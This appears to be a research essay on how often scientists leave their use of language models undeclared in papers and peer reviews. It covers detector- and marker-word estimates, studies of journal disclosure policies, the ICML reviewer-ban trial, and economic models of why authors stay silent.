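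Gray sees signs that some authors conceal their use. In spring 2024, several studies publicised words typical of language models. The best-known of these words then became rarer or stopped spreading, while less famous ones kept becoming more common. Some authors were evidently removing the obvious words from text that a model had edited. They may have wanted to hide the model's involvement or learned that "delve" is bad style, and Gray notes that the data fit both explanations.

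Gray also cites evidence on what authors disclose. In an earlier study, about 80% of disclosures mentioned proofreading and editing, and 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of 23 to 1. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, 28% of researchers said they had used AI for editing and 8% for a first draft, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. Because the survey measured reported use rather than disclosure, the comparison suggests that authors declare drafting less readily than editing, although the survey covered different people and papers.

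Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* estimates AI use with a detector instead of marker words. They ran the detector on submissions to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections from 2024. It flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably account for about 1% of the abstracts flagged in 2024. They could not measure how many AI-assisted abstracts the detector missed.

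The published summary of Evanko's results gives no disclosure rate. Alves (2025), in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*, reports from the congress where Evanko presented them that fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed using AI. This presumably means authors whose text the detector had flagged, since disclosure by a quarter of all authors would leave no gap between detected and disclosed use. Many in the audience doubted the detector's accuracy.

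Wolfrath and colleagues compared a detector's results with the declarations in each of 7,251 *JAMA Network Open* articles. The detector flagged 195 articles, six of which (3.1%) disclosed language-model help with the writing. It missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed such help, perhaps because it only looks for papers with more than 10% AI-generated text. These misses do not distort the 3.1% as long as the detector misses declared and undeclared use equally often. False alarms lower the figure, however, because authors who used no language model have nothing to declare. The detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before these tools became popular, so the true disclosure rate among assisted papers was probably somewhat higher.

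| Papers | Share with a trace | Share that declare use | Declaration probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 2025 (Saad and Ting) | 54% | 0.81% | 1.5% |
| All fields, 2024 (Gray) | 12% | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, 2022 to early 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 2.7% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| AACR journals, 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale; Alves) | 23% of abstracts | Not reported | Below 25% |
| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Unknown | At least 62% | At least 62% |

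The last row needs no estimate of prevalence. If at least 62% of ICLR submissions declared actual use, as Mohapatra and Pruthi's data suggest, the declaration probability ρ must be at least 62% even if every author used a language model. ρ therefore varies greatly between venues. It measures only whether authors declare use, not whether they do so accurately, so the 95 ICLR submissions with the same copied statement all count as declarations.

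Submission forms seem to fall in between. At BMJ Group's journals, the declared rate in 2024 was 5.7%. If those manuscripts resembled the biomedical papers in which Holzwarth and colleagues found a prevalence of 52% that year, ρ was about 11% and the other 89% of users answered "no".

### Undeclared use and rule-breaking

Text-based methods react to any change in wording, so an author who has a model polish one section counts as much as one who has it write the whole paper. Almost all of the declarations that Saad and Ting use for calibration name grammar, clarity or language editing. Evanko and Di Natale state that their detector could not distinguish new text from translation or editing. Many journals exempt some editing from disclosure, which Gray describes as the most widely accepted position, so the estimates do not show that almost all astronomers who use language models break the rules.

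Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 language models were used in 37% of papers from mostly English-speaking countries and 72% of papers from elsewhere. Much of the use they detect is probably help with English. For that reason, Saad and Ting do not interpret their own result as large-scale misconduct.

The objection doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Not every rule exempts editing, and ICMJE asks authors to be transparent about AI use at any stage, including editing. Exemptions also often cover less than the help authors get. A tool that only corrects spelling and punctuation wouldn't change "shows" to "underscores", so the marker words suggest that a model at least rephrased some sentences. Whether that goes beyond an exemption for basic checks depends on the journal and on how much the model changed.

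A simple formula shows how much hangs on this. Let c be the share of assisted papers whose use the venue's rule covers, and ρ_c the chance that their authors declare it. The share of papers that break the rule is then

π × c × (1 − ρ_c).

If a disclosure rule covering all language-model use had applied to every astronomy paper of 2025, 53% would have broken it. If the rule had covered only a tenth of the assisted papers, 5.4% of all papers would have needed a declaration. At most 0.81% had one, so between 4.6% and 5.4% would have broken the rule. Under a still narrower rule, the rate could be close to zero. Saad and Ting's data are not enough to narrow this range, because they do not include the journal each preprint went to or that journal's rule. The AAS guidelines that require authors to declare language editing appeared in September 2026, after the last paper in the collection.

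Even within one organisation, undeclared use that leaves the same trace can comply with one rule and break another. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) let authors use AI to revise or translate a meeting abstract and require disclosure only for new text or other new material. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), authors submitting to AACR's journals should declare any editing service or technology in the acknowledgements. An author who polishes an abstract with ChatGPT and doesn't mention it therefore complies with the meeting's rules but not with the journals' rules.

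Because this rule is broad, the rate of rule-breaking is easier to estimate for the AACR journals than for astronomy. If the rule already applied in 2024, if the detector was right and if fewer than a quarter of the flagged authors disclosed their use, then at least 17% of all submissions broke it. Each of these conditions is uncertain, and the disclosure figure comes from a single sentence in Alves's account.

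A reliable rate would require knowing three things about each paper: the rule in force when the authors submitted it, everything they declared on the form and in the text, and what they actually used the language model for. The last is the hardest to get. A journal could draw a random sample of its submissions and ask the authors for draft histories and chat logs, or survey them anonymously about that manuscript. The sample would have to include papers that no detector flags, because help with code, data analysis or ideas may leave no trace in the wording.

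In 2026, the organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used the AI-text detector Pangram to test submissions against the track's policy on AI-generated text, and 178 of them (18.4%) violated it. Because the test applied the track's own policy to its own submissions, this figure is closer to a rate of rule-breaking than any estimate based on marker words. However, the violation was submitting AI-generated text, so the figure does not show how many authors would have failed to declare it.

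## Whether disclosure rules change behaviour

A disclosure rule might change how much authors use language models, how often those who use one declare it, and how accurate their declarations are. These can change separately. For example, authors could use models as much as before but declare it more often, or they could add a statement that leaves out most of what the model did. The best-known study of these rules mainly compared how much authors use models, but some news reports took it as proof that authors ignore disclosure rules.

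### How He and Bu compared journals

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) compares journals that have an AI policy with journals that don't. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in February 2026, covers 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their subject categories in the Journal Citation Reports, so it describes only leading journals. He and Bu used the open database OpenAlex to collect these journals' English-language papers from January 2021 to June 2025. Many records lacked an abstract, so they filled some of the gaps from another database and dropped incomplete records, which left 5.2 million papers.

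Each journal's rules for authors were looked up by hand in January 2025. GPT-4o-mini sorted the rules into four categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results, and a person settled any disagreements between the two models. Rules that covered only reviewers or images counted as no policy. Of the 5,114 journals, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI but required disclosure, 27 prohibited it, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy. About 70% therefore had a policy. One of the two journals that allowed AI use without disclosure explains that its staff cannot screen for it consistently.

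He and Bu estimated use by applying a method from Liang et al. to the adjectives in the abstracts. Like the marker-word formula, the method treats a group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI-written text, then finds the proportion of AI content that makes the observed adjectives most likely. Counts of 110 marker words and an excess-word method gave nearly the same trend. The detector ZeroGPT, which He and Bu ran on 30 abstracts from each month, agreed less closely.

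The proportion rose steeply from 2023 in both groups of journals. On a logarithmic scale, it grew by an average of 0.042 a month in journals with a policy and 0.059 in those without. The difference was not statistically significant in a Mann–Whitney test (p = 0.72), which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. He and Bu found the same when they compared journals within broad fields, groups of countries and levels of open access.

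The sample of 5.2 million papers may make this evidence of equal growth look stronger than it is, because the test compares monthly growth rates and each group contributes only about 30 numbers. In one subgroup, growth averaged 0.077 a month with a policy and −0.020 without one, and even that gap was not significant. If the logarithms are natural, the overall averages of 0.042 and 0.059 would amount to 3.4-fold and 5.5-fold rises over 29 months. The test could therefore have missed a fairly large difference between the groups.

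### Where "0.1%" and "one in 40" come from

He and Bu also searched for declarations in 164,579 full texts, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They used keywords to find passages that might declare AI use, then had a language model judge whether each passage declared help with the writing. Only 76 (0.1%) of the papers published since 2023 contained such a declaration.

The PNAS abstract, which Price (2026) reproduces in a blog post under the article's title, gives the same numbers as the preprint. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* instead gives more than one million full-text papers, probably a mix-up with the 5.2 million abstracts or the roughly 1.9 million records with a PDF link. Bradford also reports that the declared rate rose from about 0.1% in 2023, but He and Bu's figure for early 2023 is 0.01%.

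Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reports that 0.1% of papers disclose AI use and that one in 40 suspected papers does. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators and cover different periods. The 0.1% is the share of all papers since 2023, including those that used no language model. The one in 40 is the share of papers with estimated AI use in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, 0.43% of all papers declared AI use, and He and Bu estimated that about 40 times as many, or roughly 17%, used it. The declaration probability ρ was therefore 0.43 / 17, or about 2.5%.

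The rise to 0.43% is based on very few papers. The sample contains only 4,513 texts from 2025, so at most 19 papers from the first quarter declared use. Even with 19, the true rate could be from about 0.25% to 0.66% because of sampling error alone. The 0.01% for early 2023 corresponds to about one paper.

The sample also over-represents open-access journals. Two-thirds of the full texts came from journals in which more than three-quarters of articles are open access, but those journals published only 27% of the papers in the database. He and Bu's rate is therefore probably too low for leading journals as a whole. Cokyasar found a higher rate with subscription articles included, which also suggests this.

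Their search also missed declarations that only editors can see. The management journal OBHDP shows the declaration only to editors during review but publishes it with the article after acceptance, according to its *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*. If a journal never publishes the declaration, the search could count an author who complied fully as not having disclosed.

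### The effect on use

Nearly all the policies He and Bu found allow authors to use AI. Even if every author at the 3,556 journals with a disclosure requirement had followed it, use could still have grown as fast there as at other journals. Similar growth in the two groups therefore does not show that the rules failed, but Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) takes that similarity as a sign that authors ignore disclosure requirements.

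The comparison can't show what would have happened without the policies either. He and Bu recorded whether a journal had a policy in January 2025, but not when the policy began. A journal that adopted a rule in December 2024 counts as having one throughout, even though most of the papers in the data had already been submitted by then. Wang raised this problem in a letter to PNAS. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) answer that they did not set out to estimate the causal effect of adopting a policy. They claim only that journal policies as a whole have so far neither slowed the growth of AI-assisted writing nor led to widespread public disclosure. Their data support that description, though their test of growth is weak.

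Journals choose their own policies, and editors who receive many AI-written papers have more reason to adopt a disclosure rule. Comparing journals with and without a rule could therefore hide any reduction in such papers that the rule causes. Only assigning the rule at random reliably removes these differences between journals.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The trial tested a ban for reviewers, not a disclosure rule for authors. Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to a complete ban on language models and 912 to limited use. Reviewers in the second group could use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through the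 detector Pangram, which classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited use.

The trial also shows that a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban, and 29% among those who had asked for limited use. This 30-point gap is more than twice the effect of the policy, because reviewers who already avoided language models were more likely to ask for the ban.

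In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban on language models said they had used one anyway. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught. The ban carried a serious penalty, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had violated it.

The American Association for Cancer Research's ban on AI use by reviewers seems to have had only a temporary effect. Evanko and Di Natale detected less AI-generated text in reviewers' comments in the last quarter of 2023, just after the ban began, but the amount then started rising again.

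A ban can therefore reduce language-model use, though far from completely. It is unknown whether a rule that only requires disclosure also reduces use. It might, if some authors would rather avoid language models than declare them, but a rule that explicitly permits use could also encourage more authors to try them.

### The effect on declarations

He and Bu found that two-thirds of the 76 papers with a declaration appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had one. These figures don't show whether policies made a difference, because He and Bu don't report how many of the full texts came from each group of journals. If journals with a policy had supplied only half of the texts, their disclosure rate would have been twice that of the other journals. Times Higher Education writes that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but the test in the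 preprint compares the growth of AI use.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a disclosure rule by following the same journals before and after they adopt one, and comparing them with journals that have none. In this invented example, one group of journals adopts a rule at the start of 2025 and the other never does. Each group publishes 1,000 papers a year.

| | Assisted papers, 2024 | Assisted papers, 2025 | Declarations, 2024 | Declarations, 2025 | Declaration probability, 2024 | Declaration probability, 2025 |
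|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals that adopt a rule | 400 | 600 | 8 | 48 | 2% | 8% |
| Journals without a rule | 300 | 500 | 3 | 15 | 1% | 3% |

Use grows by 200 papers in both groups, so someone who looked only at use would conclude that the rule had no effect. Comparing the two groups in 2025 suggests an effect of five percentage points on the declaration probability, but one of those points was there before the rule. Comparing the journals that adopted the rule with themselves a year earlier suggests six points, but the probability also rose by two points in journals without a rule. Subtracting that rise gives the effect of the rule:

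(8% − 2%) − (3% − 1%) = 4 percentage points.

Without the rule, authors would have declared use in 4% of the 600 assisted papers, or 24. They declared it in 48, so the rule doubled the number of declarations. This conclusion assumes that, without the rule, the probability of declaring use would have risen equally in both groups. Researchers can test the assumption by checking whether that probability changed equally in both groups in earlier years.

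The comparison group matters because declarations are becoming more common even where the rule stays the same. At the JAMA Network, the declared rate more than doubled in less than two years with no change in the requirement. In astronomy, the probability of a declaration seems to have doubled before the American Astronomical Society issued its guidelines. A study that looked only at the society's own journals before and after the guidelines could attribute to the guidelines a rise that had already begun.

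The journals that He and Bu examined would suit such a study. Nearly 800 of them added a disclosure requirement between January and October 2025, while roughly 700 still had no policy. Researchers would need to know when each rule took effect, when authors submitted each paper and, ideally, what authors declared on the submission form. They would also need a large sample, because with a declared rate of 0.4%, even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 6,000 papers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A before-and-after comparison with a second group needs considerably more.

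No published study seems to have made this comparison for a disclosure rule, or to have randomly varied the rule or the wording of the question. A journal could test the wording by randomly assigning half of its authors to see a yes/no question and the other half to see a list of tasks.

The evidence from 2026 that rules lead some authors to declare use is indirect. He and Bu suggest that policies may be leading some researchers to declare use, because the declared rate has risen. Mirończuk (2026) points out in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that their analysis does not show that the policies caused the rise. Authors were also using language models more, which would produce more declarations even if each user were no more likely to make one.

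Differences between publishers are more informative. Of the 98 engineering papers in which Cokyasar found a declaration, 79 were in Elsevier journals, which ask for a separate statement in the manuscript. None were in journals from the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Differences in use alone could explain Elsevier's higher declared rate in 2025 only if its authors used language models more than five times as often as authors at other publishers. That is unlikely, because marker words became more common in all 14 engineering fields Cokyasar studied. Authors at other publishers may have declared their use on a form instead, so the difference in public statements may be larger than the difference in honesty.

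The high declared rate at ICLR, which threatened to reject papers without a statement, also suggests that requiring disclosure increases it. But a requirement is not always enough. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that disclosure was low at the American Association for Cancer Research even though the publisher required it.

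Disclosure rules probably lead some authors to declare language-model use they would otherwise have left out, especially when the statement has a fixed place in the paper. The number of such authors is unknown.

### The effect on accuracy

Requiring everyone to answer can increase the number of declarations without making them more accurate. Some authors who would otherwise have said nothing may answer inaccurately, though not always dishonestly. In the invented example, a compulsory question could have produced up to 552 inaccurate answers in 2025, one for each assisted paper whose authors did not declare the assistance.

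A structured form can make disclosure statements more complete. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, asked 31 researchers to write a disclosure statement for one of their own papers. The researchers then filled in DAISY, an online form that asks how much AI contributed to each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and turns the answers into a statement. Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked each statement for six items: the tool, its version, the purpose, the extent of use, where in the paper the authors used it, and who is responsible for the content. The average rose from 1.9 items without the form to 4.4 with it.

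The largest gains were in details that authors otherwise left out. Only 16% of the unaided statements specified where in the paper the authors had used AI, compared with 81% of those written with the form. The share that specified the extent of use rose from 13% to 74%. The researchers had read a definition that called for the location before they wrote their first statement, so an instruction alone had not been enough.

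However, everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so part of the improvement may come from having a second try. The form also generates the sentences, which makes some items almost automatic. A form can also lead authors to omit uses that it doesn't list. DAISY had no category for literature searches, so three participants had to add them when editing their statements.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues measured how complete the statements were but did not check them against what the researchers had done. An author could fill in all six items and still report that a model made a "low" contribution to code that it mostly wrote. The identical statement that Mohapatra and Pruthi found in 95 ICLR submissions shows the same problem, because it included all the details they expected but was not specific to any paper.

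Researchers will be able to roughly compare what authors report before and after ICLR's new template for 2027, which lists the tasks that authors must declare. To find out whether the reports also became more accurate, researchers would need chat logs or draft histories from both years. No study has yet compared declarations with such records before and after a rule, so there is no good evidence on whether disclosure rules make declarations more or less accurate.

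## Why authors leave model use undeclared

An author can fail to declare the use of a language model without meaning to hide it. The rule may be unclear, or a co-author may have used a model without telling anyone. Other authors know they should declare their use and decide not to. The omission looks the same in the paper either way, so most of the evidence on motives comes from surveys and experiments.

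### Silence without intent

More researchers report confusion about the rules than fear of the consequences. Heaton's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, in which 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose and 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others see their work. One respondent was unsure what to disclose, and so tried to make any AI use undetectable.

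Journals' rules on editing, translation and code contradict each other, so authors' confusion is understandable. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), a guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, says the lack of one also causes problems for editors and reviewers. A draft threshold from the International Science Council (2026) would exempt grammar correction and polishing from disclosure, but researchers would still have to weigh "the cumulative effect of multiple or repeated AI uses", even if each use seems minor. That requires a record of use, which only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey keep.

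Authors who keep no record of their model use have to rely on memory. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues point out in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (2026) that even modest use of a model over a writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. An author who fills in the submission form a year later may remember that a chatbot redrafted the discussion section but forget that it also fixed an error in the plotting script.

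Some authors do not notice that they are using a model. Avi Staiman, who owns an author-services company and trains researchers to use AI, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that many universities supply Microsoft software with the AI assistant Copilot built into search, email and text drafting. Staiman also asks whether researchers must disclose a search with Google Scholar Labs but not one with ordinary Google Scholar. Jackson and colleagues declared their Google searches, but few authors would think to do so.

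Model use can also go undeclared when a paper has several authors, because one person usually fills in the form for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that five co-authors each used a model and that each independently has an 80% chance of remembering this and telling the person who writes the declaration. The chance that the declaration covers everyone's use is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. The paper will almost never lack a declaration altogether, because at least one of the five will mention it. If only one of them used a model, there is a 20% chance that the paper will contain no declaration, and the person who answered "no" on the form may have done so honestly.

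Forgetting and oversight do not explain all undeclared use. In a *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, those who had used AI to prepare manuscripts often said they had not disclosed it, according to Library Learning Space (2025). Since they reported the use in the poll, they had not forgotten or overlooked it. They may still have thought no rule required disclosure.

### When silence is a choice

Suppose an author knows that a model helped with a paper and that the journal's rule covers the help. Let c be the expected cost of declaring it, p the chance that someone discovers an undeclared use, F the penalty in that case, and h the author's own discomfort at concealing it. The author declares the use if

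c < pF + h.

All four are the author's own expectations, which may be wrong. This invented example measures losses in weeks of work. Declaring loses the author two weeks (c = 2), perhaps because referees ask more questions. The chance of discovery, p, is 1%, and the penalty, F, is as bad as losing 50 weeks. The expected penalty pF is only half a week, so the author declares only if the discomfort of staying silent is worse than losing a week and a half.

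| Chance of discovery, p | Penalty, F | Expected penalty, pF | Discomfort needed for the author to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | More than 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | More than 1 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | More than 1.95 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | More than 1.9 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | None |

Doubling the penalty F raises the expected loss from staying silent by half a week when the chance of detection p is 1%, and by a twentieth of a week when p is 0.1%. An author who feels no discomfort stays silent at either penalty and either value of p. Doubling p would have the same effect as doubling F, because the expected loss is p times F. But p can rise a hundredfold from 1%, while a journal that already threatens retraction and a ban can add little to F.

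Authors can also compromise by declaring only the most harmless part of their model use, or by picking a lower AI-use tier where a venue asks for one. This takes little effort, relieves some of the discomfort and gives an editor less reason to look further. Ans and colleagues warn that mandatory disclosure can produce silence and disclosure "theatre" if it ignores the social pressures on authors.

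### What declaring costs

Part of c is paperwork. Some scholars want authors to submit all their prompts and the model's outputs, even if the model only helped with the writing, so that editors can check who did the work. Earp and colleagues object that finding, exporting, redacting and anonymising these records could take many hours. They predict that some otherwise honest researchers would skip the declaration to avoid the work, while dishonest ones would leave out their AI use or doctor the record. No experiment has tested this prediction, but it follows from the inequality because the requirement raises c for everyone who declares. Earp and colleagues do support a short AI-use declaration in every paper.

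The rest of c depends on how other people react to disclosure. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less across 13 experiments. For manuscripts, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that perceived quality falls by 0.32 points on a five-point scale when readers learn of AI assistance.

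*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports an experiment in which the penalty for using a language model grew with the amount of use. People counted emojis in five grids and could consult a model's answers for most of them. Each person with a perfect score earned a £1 bonus. Another 491 British adults then decided whether to spend some of their own money to destroy part of that bonus. In some cases they knew how often the person had actually consulted the model, and in others only how often the person reported doing so.

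The adults destroyed an average of 32% of the bonus when someone reported using the model for all five grids, compared with 11.5% when someone reported not using it. A person who had used it throughout could therefore expect to lose about 21 pence more by admitting this than by denying it. For someone who had used it once, the difference was about 3 pence. Counting emojis is very different from writing a paper, and people may resent a bonus earned without effort more than a well-edited article. Participants who regularly used language models increased the punishment less for heavier use, so this penalty may fall as more people use them.

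Readers of research abstracts were more forgiving. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT, with trust scored from −2 to +2. Some abstracts were the originals, and the rest had been edited or written from scratch by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. About half of the readers knew which version they were rating. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance.

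| Abstract | Average trust, authorship hidden | Average trust, authorship stated |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Trust was much higher when readers were told that a model had edited the abstract than when they were left to guess, so c could even be negative for this use. But Akpinar and colleagues had asked the guessing readers to judge whether a model had been involved, and many searched the text for clues instead of assessing its merit. An ordinary reader of a paper with no declaration may not think about AI at all, in which case the author loses nothing by staying silent.

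For an author tempted to conceal a model's help, the more useful ratings are those of abstracts whose origin was disclosed. Among these, readers trusted model-edited abstracts about as much as human-written ones (0.83 and 0.78), and model-written ones less (0.54). With only 69 readers, these differences are rough estimates.

AI reviewers show a similar pattern. Authors may need to take them into account because ICLR has already sent its reviewers feedback from a language model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six AI reviewers rated versions of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions that differed only in the statement on AI use. Statements about writing help, AI-written code or AI help with the research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement credited AI with all the work, and three gave significantly lower ones when it described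 an AI research agent.

Other experiments found no penalty. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, people who received a message from a partner showed similar trust in the partner whether they knew that the partner had written with AI, knew that the partner had written alone, or did not know either way. *Man vs. machine* reports that readers of research blogs in eleven countries did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew its source.

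These results suggest that readers mainly penalise work that a model did in place of a person, and care much less about help with wording. Most authors who declare language editing probably lose little by it, although the consistent loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggests that declaring it can still do them some harm.

Authors may still expect a greater risk, because a paper has to get past several people. Staiman says authors stay silent mainly because they fear that a single editor or referee who dislikes AI could recommend rejection. If each of five people independently had a 5% chance of holding a declaration against the paper, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. At the JAMA Network, rejected manuscripts were more likely to contain a declaration, but that does not show that the declarations hurt their chances.

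Declaring model use is also riskier for some authors than for others. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that declaring the use of a model for translation can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker and expose the paper to prejudice. They suggest hiding such declarations from referees during review. Declaring can also protect an author, because a statement made in advance is useful evidence if a detector later wrongly flags more model use than the author declared.

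### The risk of discovery

Nobody seems to have measured p. Staiman writes that some authors know publishers don't check carefully and take the risk. A suspicious editor still has to establish that the author used a model in a way the rule covers. If editors suspected one in ten undeclared uses and could confirm one in ten of those suspicions, p would be 1%, as in the example.

Authors can also lower p. Staiman's company is receiving more requests from authors to remove the signs of AI from texts that a model wrote or translated. Some of these authors fear failing a detector test, and others fear that an editor will notice. Staiman adds that many researchers see AI writing as similar to plagiarism and so try to make it undetectable, even though most publishers allow it.

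The size of the penalty, F, is also uncertain, because journals that follow the ICMJE set their own sanctions. ICLR made a more definite threat of desk rejection, but its clear instructions may have contributed as much as the threat to its high rate of declared use.

### Discomfort and shame

*Secret Use of Large Language Models* (2024) divides the causes of secret use into users' own judgement of what they are doing and the judgement they expect from others. These roughly correspond to h and c, respectively. The study also distinguishes passive non-disclosure, in which people don't volunteer their use but would admit it if asked, from active concealment, in which they hide it even when asked.

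Knowingly answering "no" to a direct question on a submission form is presumably more uncomfortable than passively leaving a statement out of a paper, so a compulsory question should make honest disclosure more likely. Yet at BMJ Group's journals, which ask such a question, perhaps only 11% of authors who used a model declared it. If that rough estimate is right, either a false "no" causes little discomfort or many authors thought their use did not count.

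Many authors feel comfortable with their undeclared use of models. Yusuf, Mouas and Al-khresheh (2025) surveyed 777 researchers for *Understanding the Psychological Factors Associated with (non) Disclosure Behaviour after GenAI Usage*. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, the survey suggests that researchers may not disclose AI use because they decide for themselves that it was appropriate or because they come to see it as normal. As an example of the first reason, Staiman cites an early-career researcher who told him that he does not report AI help with tasks he could have done himself. A researcher who follows such a personal rule can violate a journal's policy without feeling guilty.

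The readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment were also divided on whether authors have a duty to disclose. About 39% strongly supported disclosure. Another 35%, who were enthusiastic about language models, on average disagreed that authors should always disclose their use in research or writing. If authors hold similar views, then for many of them h is close to zero and only the expected penalty weighs against c.

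Discomfort at concealing AI use encourages people to declare it, but shame about using AI makes declaring harder. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) looked for such shame by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The questions were the same for both, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. Students reported much more use by their peers than by themselves. Across the whole group, the two sets of answers should have roughly matched if students had answered accurately and known their peers' habits.

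KQED puts the gap at 30 percentage points and notes that students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. Kale, one of the researchers, suspects under-reporting, because students don't want to seem dishonest or incapable to their peers. The evidence doesn't establish which explanation is right, since a few friends who constantly talk about ChatGPT could make its use seem more common than it is. The participants were also students, not researchers submitting papers.

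*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes misreporting to look good as a common problem in surveys on sensitive subjects, and it can also distort surveys about disclosure. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 researchers by Springer Nature and TBI Communications, a third of respondents said they had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026, *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*). In medicine, only 9% said they never disclose it, and 70% said they always do.

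The survey answers from medicine are hard to reconcile with what authors declare on submission forms. If authors had used a model on only one medical manuscript in five and declared it 70% of the time, the declared rate would be 14%, more than twice what BMJ Group's journals and the JAMA Network recorded. The survey covered different people, but some respondents probably overstated how often they disclose, or did not count routine editing as AI use.

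### Why readers learn little from silence

A classic economic theory predicts that this kind of silence should not last. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) model sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. Sellers may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers expect a seller with good news to share it, so they treat silence as bad news, and eventually every seller except the worst discloses quality.

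Suppose that readers value human work and that there are three equally common types of author, who did 100%, 60% and 20% of the work themselves. If no one discloses their share, readers assume the average, 60%. Authors who did all the work benefit from proving it, so they disclose. The average among the remaining authors is then 40%, which gives those who did 60% a reason to disclose too. Only those who did 20% stay silent, so readers know that any silent author did 20%.

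The argument fails when authors cannot prove that they used no AI. A chat log can show that an author used a model, but no log can show that the author never used another one. Authors who did only 20% of the work themselves can write "no AI was used" just as easily as those who did all of it. Because the statement doesn't distinguish the two groups, authors who relied on AI have no reason to disclose it, and readers never come to treat silence as a sign of heavy use.

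In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants destroyed 9.7% of the bonus when they knew that someone had not used the model, and 11.5% when they had only that person's word for it. They were slightly suspicious of the denial but treated it far more leniently than an admission of heavy use. A heavy user who lied would have been punished almost as lightly as someone known not to have used the model.

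Where only authors who used a model have to make a statement, silence looks like a sign that no model was used. Innocent omissions also make deliberate ones harder to detect. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that silence need not expose a seller if buyers think the seller may have no information to share. Likewise, a reader who knows that authors forget, or never hear what their co-authors did, cannot assume that a silent author is hiding something.

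Castellacci and colleagues compare the result to Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. Hiring committees and editors who cannot tell a researcher's work from a model's may select people who are good at using AI instead of good researchers. The disadvantages of declaring fall on the individual author, while the benefit goes to science as a whole. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary norms cannot solve this problem and that disclosure must be mandatory, standardised and verifiable.

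### The comparison with financial interests

Journals also rely on authors to declare payments from companies, but researchers can check some of those declarations against the companies' records. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike et al., 2009) compared disclosures at an orthopaedic surgeons' meeting with payments reported by five makers of hip and knee implants. The physicians had disclosed 71% of the payments, and 79% of those directly related to their presentations. When asked about undisclosed payments, they most often said the payment was unrelated to the presentation. Others had misunderstood the rules.

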